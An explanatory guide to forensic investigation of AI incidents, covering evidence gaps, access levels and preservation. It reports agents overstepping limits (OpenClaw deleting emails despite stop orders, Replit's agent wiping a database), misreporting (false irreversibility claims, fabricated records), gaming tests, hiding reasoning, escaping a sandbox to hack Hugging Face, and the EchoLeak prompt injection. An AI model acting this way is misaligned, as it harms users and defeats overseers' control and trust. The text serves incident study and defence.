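# Investigating AI safety incidents when evidence is incomplete and access is restricted

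## What is an AI incident investigation, and why is its evidence incomplete?

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into a single event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Investigators collect the surviving records, identify explanations that could account for them, and test those explanations against one another. They may work for the company that built the system, for a regulator or court, or independently. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for studying accidents and near-misses, but AI has little comparable. According to AI Investigations, an open reference site for practitioners, there is no established method for investigating AI incidents and no shared standard of evidence.

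For investigators, the most useful definition of an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have led to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses separate terms for actual and potential harm. An "incident" leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, while a "hazard" could plausibly lead to such harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts these definitions. The distinction matters to anyone compiling statistics, but less to an investigator, who often does not know at the start whether any damage occurred and needs much the same records either way.

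### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave access to her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to complete a task. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to list or delete messages. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result. Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

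The agent started deleting. Yue posted screenshots of the exchange, which Simon Willison (2026) describes on his weblog. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

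Yue's explanation depends on the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. Instructions, conversation and the results of every tool call all take up that space. When a long session fills it, the program compacts the history by having a model write a short summary to replace it. Yue had run the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". She was less certain in a reply that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reproduces. Before the event, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but she added that she might have missed one: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

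Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026), but everything publicly known about the cause still comes from her. AI Investigations, in a June 2026 review, lists the case as "no investigation published" and describes the compaction explanation as the operator's own reconstruction. No outside examination of her session is known to have appeared since.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether the story could be true. They built an inbox of 460 emails from public datasets, gave an agent nearly the same instruction, and let compaction happen once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then told the agent to carry on, without ever approving a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30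 of them. The instruction survived in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions had lost it.

Those figures make Yue's account credible but don't confirm it. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%), so the loss clearly raised the risk. Yet 47 sessions lost the instruction and deleted nothing. The 100 sessions also continue from only 20 separate summaries, so they provide weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory (2026)* supports the general mechanism. It reports that the compaction prompt of Claude Code, a coding agent, preserved 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five, but none of these researchers worked from Yue's records.

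Her account also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed. She sent them after the deletions had begun, so a summary written earlier cannot have dropped them. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished a run of commands, or they may have reached the model and it carried on anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If so, her exact wording may have mattered.

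An investigator would look for the answer in the transcript, which records an agent run's instructions, reasoning and actions, and the results returned to the agent. The reasoning is the chain of thought, text that a model writes before it answers or acts. According to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, documentation from some months after the event, session records are stored on the machine that hosts the agent. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, adds that the program saves each compaction summary into the session's history. If Yue's version worked the same way and the file still exists, someone could check within minutes whether the summary contains her sentence, but nobody has published the result of such a check.

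### Reports, audits, monitoring and post-mortems

Several other activities produce documents that resemble an investigation's findings. One is incident reporting, which gives notice that something occurred. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers Yue's case. Its editors created the entry in June, four months after the event, from a single news article, and wrote that the agent "attempted to delete" her emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. A reader who compares the two cannot tell whether Yue lost any emails. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, and contain no activity logs, system details or information about the agent's tools. The databases are useful for counting incidents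 and spotting trends.

An audit checks whether a system or a company meets set requirements, and can be done when nothing has gone wrong. Routine monitoring continuously watches running systems for signs of trouble chosen in advance. It may prompt an investigation, and its logs may turn out to be the best evidence, but an alarm alone does not explain what happened.

A company's own post-mortem is the closest thing to an independent investigation. The staff who write it have the logs, the documentation and the system itself, and they may do the job well. But Ezell and colleagues point out that companies mostly keep their methods of analysis private, follow no common standard, face no outside check and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. In an independent investigation, people outside the company choose the questions and decide what to publish, but they usually have worse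 access to the evidence.

### Four questions that need different evidence

"What went wrong?" combines four questions: what happened, what caused it, who or what is responsible, and what would prevent a repeat. Evidence that settles one may not help answer another.

Investigators need a timeline to establish what happened. The transcript supplies much of it, and records that the agent could not edit are better still. The email provider's server log would show how many messages moved, when, and whether they went to a recoverable trash folder. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports from the screenshots that the agent announced a "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. This announcement does not prove that the agent completed the plan. The news site TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox, according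 to the copy of its story in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026).

Establishing the cause is harder, because a sequence of events shows only their order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the same sequence as in Yue's case. It warns that a task may fail after compaction even though compaction played no causal part, so an analyst should name compaction as the cause only where the preserved trace supports that. A causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, so testing it requires the system's settings, the log of recent changes, and ideally the chance to run the same model again with one thing changed.

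An incident rarely has a single cause. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, design and the company's standing instructions to its model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors. By cognitive errors they mean observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and they don't claim that the model has a mind like a person's. If Yue is right, her case has all three: a summariser that dropped a limit, a very large inbox with a working delete command, and an agent that treated a request for suggestions as an order.

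Even full access does not guarantee an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had trained the model and had both its training history and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns input into output. Yet in its published explanation, which Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI said only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

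Technical records alone cannot settle who was responsible, because responsibility depends on each party's duties. Investigators also need contracts, warnings, documentation and evidence of what each party knew. The main parties are usually the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, the organisation or person that puts it to use. The OpenClaw case also involves the programmers who wrote the software around the model. Yue was deployer, user and victim at once, and called the affair a "rookie mistake". She was admitting a lapse in her own care, which is not evidence of whether the software handled her instruction properly.

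Investigators can sometimes work out how to prevent a repeat of an incident before they know its cause. If OpenClaw had refused every deletion until Yue pressed a button outside the agent's control, her mail would have been safe whether compaction had dropped her instruction, a leftover "be proactive" line had overridden it, or the model had failed to obey it. The agent's own remedy was weaker. It wrote a rule about prior approval into its memory file, where text effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. This keeps the instruction from being lost but doesn't make the agent obey it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to their agent straight after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. They had more success with a small second model that lists the user's standing instructions and attaches the list to each summary. In their wider tests,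 more than 90% of instructions survived. To choose between such repairs, an investigator needs tests of the repaired system, which records of the original incident don't contain.

### Three kinds of gap

According to AI Investigations, the evidence usually "either was never captured, sits inside one company, or is whatever the operator kept". Investigators face three kinds of gap and can do different things about each.

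Some evidence is missing because nobody recorded it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company does not store the customer's inputs and outputs by default. If an agent causes harm under such an agreement and the customer kept no log, investigators have no transcript to request. Good records can also have gaps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

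Some evidence is overwritten or altered before an investigator can see it, mostly through the passage of time. As of May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, so an investigator who arrived in the sixth week could find that a session with no detected breach was gone. Agents can also destroy or alter evidence. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. It then falsely stated that the deletion could not be reversed and fabricated records, according to the case file in AI Investigations. If an agent could write to its own records, an investigator has to treat all of them as doubtful until an independent copy confirms them. In Yue's case, the agent edited its memory file after the deletions. The edit was harmless in intent, but the file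 no longer shows what the agent was working from at six o'clock that evening.

**Sometimes the holder of the evidence withholds it.** In 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give up confidential data, with no action by the user. Microsoft repaired the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices outline the attack but omit the details that would show how and why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues could therefore list likely contributing factors but could not determine, for example, whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair. Microsoft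 may have had good reason to withhold these details, since a full account of a security flaw can help attackers. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements can also prevent companies from sharing evidence.

No legal power can produce a log that nobody kept, so the decision to record has to be made before the incident. To guard against alteration, investigators need to act quickly and have copies that the agent can't reach. If evidence is withheld, the holder must agree or be compelled to share it, and how much access the holder gives then limits what anyone can conclude. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether evidence was never recorded, was altered or is being withheld. Yue's session record may be intact on her Mac mini, or OpenClaw's clean-up settings may have removed it months ago. It contains her private correspondence, and she is under no known obligation to show it to anyone.

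## What can be concluded at each level of access?

Yue's session file, if it survives, would show what her agent read and did, but not how the developer had trained the underlying model to treat an instruction like "don't action until I tell you to". Yue has no way of finding that out, and many investigators are in the same position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that investigators should plan an inquiry around the evidence they can access. It defines three levels of access and sets out what an investigator at each level can collect, preserve, analyse and report.

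### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights, its training data and settings, and the data from any fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training for a particular purpose). The investigator is usually the model's developer. The files don't change by themselves, so they are fairly easy to preserve. The investigator computes and signs a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.

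Investigators can then estimate which training examples most influenced an answer, or compare the model's weights with those of an earlier, sound version. They can also examine the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, and look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the resulting report to give a causal account with reproducible findings. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, which seems right. They warn that these techniques give indications rather than proof, and that results from large models are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently.

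Grey-box access covers the deployment but not the model's internals. A company that builds a service on another firm's model typically has this level of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common position and the one from which people most often first notice an incident. The company has its logs, prompts, records of tool calls and software settings. It may also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for material to add to the prompt. Staff constantly add and remove documents and change settings, so the investigator has to take dated copies quickly.

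An investigator with these records works mainly by reconstructing the incident. They line up the logs, look for a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in something the model read), and rerun the old inputs through whatever parts of the system they control. They can then report which cause is more probable and trace part of the path to the harm. They should also list the internals they could not examine, so that nobody reads the report as making a stronger causal claim than it does.

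Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside. Investigators with this access are typically regulators or outside response teams who arrive after the event. They can save dated transcripts and whatever version label the model's provider reports, but must ask for anything more. They can send the system new inputs and look for patterns in the answers. They can also train a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the original's answers, and study that instead. A finding about the surrogate holds for the original only if the imitation is close in the relevant respect, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list measuring that uncertainty as an open problem. They say a black-box report should describe behaviour and claim little about its cause.

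They also call the three levels idealised, because real access tends to be a mixture. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run tests that a closed service does not permit. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a set of practice investigations into model misbehaviour, covers only open models for this reason.

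A developer can have the opposite problem, with full access to the model but no transcript of the incident, if its customer had a zero-data-retention agreement. Outsiders with unusually deep access may have the same problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Anthropic employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture with them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR team could therefore learn a lot about how Anthropic trained a model and still be unable to read the session in which a customer's agent did harm.

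### A financial assistant seen from three positions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the scheme with an invented case in which a regulated financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, its conversation history with customers, and a transaction tool that policy checks are supposed to guard. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

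Several explanations fit. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted an entry in the retrieval store or got a malicious instruction into a prompt. The provider may have updated the model. The checks on the transaction tool may have been too weak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to also consider, in every case, that nobody attacked the system and the model did harm while working as built.

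Three parties investigate the incident. The provider, which has white-box access, saves and signs the weights and fine-tuning data, then uses training-data attribution to link the steering to poisoned examples. The paper grades this conclusion as high confidence.

The advice firm has grey-box access. It freezes the retrieval store, exports its records with hashes and timestamps, and compares prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy logs. The suspicious retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which considerably weakens it as an explanation. The policy checks are harder to rule out. They ran as configured, but the configuration may have been at fault, since a transaction went through that should not have. The firm reaches medium confidence.

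The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can build a surrogate and show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or in what the model was given to read. It therefore has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

The case illustrates the scheme but cannot test it, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose both the true cause and the grades. They call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and note that nobody has yet evaluated it on a set of real investigations. Some of the workflow's steps, particularly preserving black-box evidence, depend on tools that are still immature.

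The grades measure confidence only about the cause of the steering, and the three parties would rank differently on other questions. The firm is best placed to know whether its own policy checks ran. A regulator with bank records and signed client statements could be almost certain that an unauthorised transaction took place, without any access to the model. In the example's final report, the firm grades each claim separately, but it marks the externally observed behaviour as low confidence because the model has since changed. That seems too harsh, because although nobody can now reproduce the behaviour, a dated transcript of what the assistant told a client is as reliable as it was before the change.

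A second difficulty is that the provider usually holds the strong evidence. In the example, the provider's finding counts against itself, since the poisoned data were its own. If it had reported that its data were clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked. They would have had only an interested party's assurance, even if the provider had high confidence in its finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the provider usually keeps the weights and training data, which last longest and often explain most, while the people who first suffer the harm depend on records that disappear much sooner.

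### Is it still the same model?

The regulator in the example learns late in its inquiry that the provider has already updated the model. Providers can replace or retire a model without announcing it, and a service may send requests to different models under one product name. Someone who tests the service a month after the harm may therefore be testing a different model from the one in use at the time. If the service behaves well in the test, the provider may have fixed the original fault, the fault may have been in the inputs, or the result may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

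A product name doesn't identify a specific version of a model, since GPT-4o kept its name through the update that made it flattering. Changes outside the weights can matter as much as changes to them. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the Grok chatbot began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, which would not have appeared in even a perfect record of Grok's weights.

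Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a remedy they call model version attestation. It is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They do not specify how to build one. In a simple version, the provider would attach a signed fingerprint of the model and its configuration to each answer. If the provider later supplied a copy for testing, the investigator would recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matched the original.

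Without such a record, the regulator has to assume that it is testing the right system. A record would let it check, and if the models did not match, the regulator would know to stop drawing conclusions about the incident from its own tests. But a record would not let anyone run a model that the provider has deleted. A signature also proves only that the provider made a statement, so outsiders would need further assurance that the fingerprinted model was the one answering. Even after identifying the model that caused the harm, investigators would still need to find out why.

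### Which information to request

An investigator who writes to a company needs to ask for specific items, which Ezell and colleagues group into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Every incident report should include some of this information, and developers and deployers should keep the rest and release it to investigators on request. Investigators use it to test hypotheses about the system, contextual and cognitive factors in an incident, and each kind of information is more relevant to some factors than to others.

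System documentation and access mainly help investigators examine system factors, which stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. Ezell and colleagues divide these into the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. Documents might show, for instance, that a developer rewarded answers that users liked, which can teach a model to agree with people rather than correct them. Documents may not be enough, though, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

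Contextual factors vary with the task, and information about the agent's tools often identifies the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent can't get the history and gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the conversation might blame a careless model, but the service's error records would show the refused requests. Tools can also cause problems when an agent has far more access than its task requires, when it doesn't see all the error messages its commands produce, or when a tool's description contains a malicious instruction.

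Activity logs also help identify contextual factors, since they record what the agent encountered, and they are the main evidence of cognitive errors. These errors occur closest in time to the incident, but Ezell and colleagues regard them as products of the system and its context. The chain of thought can show them unusually clearly. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, it showed a strategy to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small automated checks that programmers run on code.

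The same line of research found that a developer who penalises a model for such reasoning during training can teach it to hide the bad behaviour instead. This complicates the division into levels. A deployer with complete logs may be unable to judge whether to trust an innocent chain of thought, because that depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not mention the chain of thought in their definitions. It would fit best with the grey-box records, but a deployer has it only if the developer's service passes it on.

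One incident can involve several factors. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and advise analysts to use whichever one leads to a useful repair. Both do in this example, because the developer can improve the filter and the deployer can block the page.

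### METR's questions about motive and training

Most of the methods so far are for finding out how an agent came to do something. It is harder to establish whether the agent would do it again elsewhere, and whether it knew that nobody wanted it to. METR addressed this problem on 28 July 2026 in "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents". A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, and the incidents are those in which agents take sophisticated actions against human intent. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In May METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,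 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A model's motive matters in practice because it affects which fix will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a research post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action alone does not show a model to be misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. A simple text filter may be enough to stop an innocent mistake, but a model that is subverting the rules on purpose will find a way round it, so the developer will need stronger and more expensive measures.

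The Decoder describes two groups of questions in METR's framework. The first covers the scope and character of the misbehaviour. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also investigate whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in different circumstances.

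Investigators can answer much of this from complete transcripts, provided these include the reasoning and cover every agent involved. They cannot answer the last question this way, because no record of what an agent did can show what it would have done in a situation that never arose. METR therefore asks that investigators be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar settings. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, another Alignment Forum post, proposes such an experiment. Researchers would tell the model that OpenAI staff were watching its progress closely, and see whether it attacked less often. A clear drop would suggest that the model knew the attack was unwelcome, but would not be conclusive, since the model might take the notice as a new instruction.

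An investigator could run this sort of experiment without the weights by querying the exact version of the model through an ordinary interface, with the original prompts and tools restored. The ability to run the model is therefore worth negotiating for separately, because even extensive access to logs may not include it.

METR's second group of questions is about the root cause. They cover whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful results, strengthened the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause. To answer them, METR wants investigators to interview staff and run prompt-based classifiers over the training data. A prompt-based classifier is a language model with written instructions to label each record. Investigators can use it to count how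 often similar incidents occurred in training without reading millions of records themselves.

A high count would suggest, but not show, that the training episodes produced the later behaviour. An ablation, in which the developer trains a model again without some of the data and compares the results, would test this more directly. METR describes ablations as helpful for an even more thorough inquiry. Of everything on the list, outsiders are least likely to obtain an ablation, because it requires the developer's computing power as well as its data.

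A full investigation like this could take weeks or months, so METR also supports narrower first inquiries that give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner. By late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published one such inquiry, into the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought and arranged conversations with staff. Greenblatt's summary mentions no opportunity to run the models.

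Under the agreement with OpenAI, the inquiry covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Those limits, which Greenblatt states openly, probably made a report possible within weeks. They also excluded much of METR's second group of questions. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but almost all the data in the inquiry came from 7 to 13 July. The transcripts could show how agents reasoned once the habit existed, but finding out how it began would require a longer follow-up inquiry that examined the earlier training runs.

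### The least access for each type of question

The table assumes that the records are genuine and complete. It gives the minimum that could support an answer, and in several rows the answer would still be tentative.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system produce this harmful output? | Black-box: dated inputs and outputs | How often it happens, and why |
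| Does the service behave this way now? | Black-box: permission to send test inputs | Whether this is the model that did the harm |
| What did the agent do, and in what order? | Grey-box: transcript and tool-call records, preferably with logs the agent could not edit | Why it chose those actions |
| Did a malicious instruction or corrupted document reach the model? | Grey-box: the full prompt and a dated copy of the retrieval store | Whether that input caused the behaviour |
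| Did the deployer's safeguards run as configured? | Grey-box: settings and policy logs | Whether the configuration was adequate |
| What reasons did the agent give as it worked? | Grey-box, plus the raw chain of thought | Whether the text reflects what drove the behaviour |
| Did several agents cooperate? | Grey-box: transcripts and messages from all of them | Whether they would do so in other settings |
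| Would the behaviour have occurred with one input changed? | Grey-box records, plus the ability to run the exact model version | How the tendency arose in training |
| Would the agent have done something worse? | The ability to run the exact model version in new test situations | How well the tests match real use |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | White-box: training data and records, ideally with ablations | The combined effect of several changes |
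| Will the planned repair work? | For a block outside the model, the repaired deployment; for retraining, the new model and the ability to run it | Situations that the tests did not cover |
| What did staff know, and when? | Interviews and internal documents, at any level of technical access | Anything that nobody wrote down or remembers |

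## What should be secured and examined first?

Access is useful only while the records still exist, so investigators rank evidence by how quickly it disappears and collect the shortest-lived items first. They call this ranking the order of volatility. An agent's working memory may vanish when its program closes, and a log may last a day, while a developer may keep a model's weights for years.

The usual reference for ordinary computers is *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), also known as RFC 3227. Its example order of collection starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the layout of the network and archive media. Brezinski and Killalea also tell investigators to finish collecting before they start analysing,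 because the contents of memory may be lost while someone reads a disk that could have been examined later.

### Nine layers of evidence in an AI system

Dehghantanha and Homayoun keep the principle behind RFC 3227 but propose a new list for AI systems, ordered by the stages of running and training a model rather than by a computer's hardware.

| Layer, from most to least volatile | What an investigator needs to recover it |
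|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on the chips that run it | Special recording tools installed before the incident |
| 2. The assembled context window: everything the model received for one answer | A system that was already logging or intercepting it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A traffic capture that was already running |
| 4. Memory of the host machine and the agent program | A memory copy made before the program closes, and tools that can read it |
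| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Logging that someone had switched on |
| 6. The retrieval store | A dated copy made before its documents change |
| 7. Saved agent traces and the agent's memory files | Agent software that saves them |
| 8. Model weights and checkpoints | Cooperation from whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and history | Cooperation from the original developer |

Real software doesn't always follow this order. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to see which files had changed, and read the source code. By default, OpenClaw's register of sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts for smaller tasks) could lose an entry 60 minutes after creating it. The register belongs in layer seven, but its entries may disappear long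 before the runtime logs in layer five, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours. This deletion runs at startup, so an operator who restarts OpenClaw the next day to see what happened may destroy the log they need. An investigator needs to check the actual retention settings before relying on any general list.

People harmed by an incident usually have trouble getting evidence from either end of the order. The top layers last only moments and can be recovered only if someone prepared to capture them. The developer holds the bottom layers, which often best explain the cause. A deployer can typically reach only the layers in between.

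Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would explain more. The durable evidence will probably still be there later. But model weights last only as long as the developer keeps them, so an injured party should ask the developer early to preserve them.

### Stopping an agent without erasing its state

Closing a harmful agent's program can erase its context window, which may be the only record of the information the agent was acting on. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook for whoever responds to an incident, proposes four containment steps and advises taking the mildest one that stops the harm. The playbook is based on public accounts of incidents and has not yet been field-tested.

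The mildest step is to revoke the agent's keys, permissions and login sessions at the services it uses, such as the email provider. The agent keeps running but can no longer act there. If that fails, the operator disconnects the machine from the network. The next option is to suspend the program, which keeps its memory intact so that someone can copy it later. The operator should kill the program or cut the power only if the harm continues, and should first photograph the screen if possible and note the time and who made the decision.

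Yue went straight to the last step, killing the program. Revoking OpenClaw's access to her mailbox might have stopped the deletions just as well, if the email service had applied the change immediately. How much evidence she lost by killing the program depends on what it had already saved. The version that Gruber and Hilgert examined saved a transcript to disk and marked where compaction had occurred, but it never stored the full context window as the model received it.

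The mild steps also carry risks. An agent without permissions is still running, and each refused command may add an error message to its context. In a long session, those messages could trigger compaction and replace the history that the operator wants to save. The agent may still be able to change files on its own machine. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a computer can set off a hidden program that wipes evidence. They had human intruders in mind, but an agent that can write and schedule programs could leave one too. It therefore seems wise to suspend the agent promptly after revoking its access.

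Stopping the main program may not stop sub-agents, cloud jobs or scheduled tasks that the agent set up, and the agent may also have created new accounts. AI Investigations recommends listing every account and permission the agent held, then checking each one for activity.

When someone could be physically hurt, AI Investigations puts stopping the harm ahead of preserving evidence, without exception. Its examples are medical, vehicle and industrial systems, and messages to vulnerable people. In these cases, the operator should use the control most certain to stop the harm, even if it destroys every record. The playbook ranks irreversible loss of data next, then money, then reputation. It should also matter whose loss it is, because an operator may choose to lose a few more of her own emails to get a better record, but she shouldn't make that choice for strangers.

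The playbook also suggests watching an agent for 60 seconds before acting, if that is safe, because its behaviour is evidence. Recording the screen while the operator revokes the agent's access would capture much of the same behaviour without the delay. Fire crews face a similar conflict between acting quickly and preserving evidence. *Preserve evidence for investigation*, guidance from the UK's National Fire Chiefs Council, tells them to protect or retrieve evidence that their work might destroy, and to record their observations if they have to move anything.

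### Preserving the evidence

Once the harm has stopped, the investigator should take a snapshot of the system before anyone patches, updates or tidies it. AI Investigations recommends copying the agent's whole directory, including its session logs, settings and memory files, and working only from the copy. The investigator should also record the exact versions of the model and the agent software.

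Material on the internet needs copying too. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a programming library, after the project rejected a change the agent had proposed. The post is the main evidence in that case, and it could have been deleted at any time. According to AI Investigations, there is no standard for preserving an agent's session or its context window, so investigators should record every command they use to copy them.

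The investigator then computes a hash of each file and stores the hashes where nobody under investigation can change them. If a file's hash still matches later, the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but it may already have been false or incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, while the mail gateway's own log shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28, while a chain of hashes over the software's own log flagged none. Copying the records of outside services is therefore as important as hashing the agent's own.

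Each item also needs a timestamp in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), with a note of how far the source's clock was off. Yue's screenshots show that she typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 p.m. Establishing which deletions came after that message would require aligning her device's clock with the email server's. An outside timestamping service can also show that a file existed in a particular form by a certain time, though it can't stop anyone from deleting the file. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how investigators can register only the file's hash, which keeps sensitive contents private.

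A custody record tracks each item of evidence from its discovery onward. Brezinski and Killalea say it should show who found and collected the item, where and when, and who later handled or examined it. It should also show who held the item during each period, how they stored it, and when and how it changed hands. A gap in the record gives anyone who dislikes the findings a reason to dispute them, even though it doesn't prove tampering.

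On the same day, the investigator should send the developer a preservation request. AI Investigations recommends naming the account and the time window, and asking the developer to extend retention until the investigation ends. The request should also cover the model version. The developer only has to keep the evidence, not hand it over, so it can agree before confidentiality questions are settled. A deployer can use its own records to make the request precise. For its Copilot and Azure AI services, Microsoft (2026) advises investigators to first establish who used the system, when, and which services were involved, and then examine what data the system accessed.

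The last document lists the records that had already disappeared. Zhao treats a lost log as a finding. In the invented case, a storage migration destroyed an hour of records from the server that holds human approvals. No surviving record shows whether anyone approved an email sent during that hour, so the correct verdict is that the question is undecidable. Reporting a violation would wrongly treat the missing record as proof that nobody approved the email. Each entry should state what the record was, who held it, why it disappeared and which question its loss leaves open.

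### A rule for ranking lines of enquiry

An order of volatility ranks evidence only by how soon it will disappear. After the first urgent steps, following it can lead an investigator to spend an afternoon saving a short-lived log that every explanation predicts equally well. It helps to write down the live hypotheses first. AI Investigations starts with five: a malfunction, outside manipulation, an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, operator error, and an event that did not happen as described. Its next step is to identify evidence that would distinguish them, rather than to pick the one that feels right.

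A simple score can combine this with the practical constraints:

*priority = (diagnostic value × chance of obtaining it × chance of losing it by waiting) ÷ hours needed*

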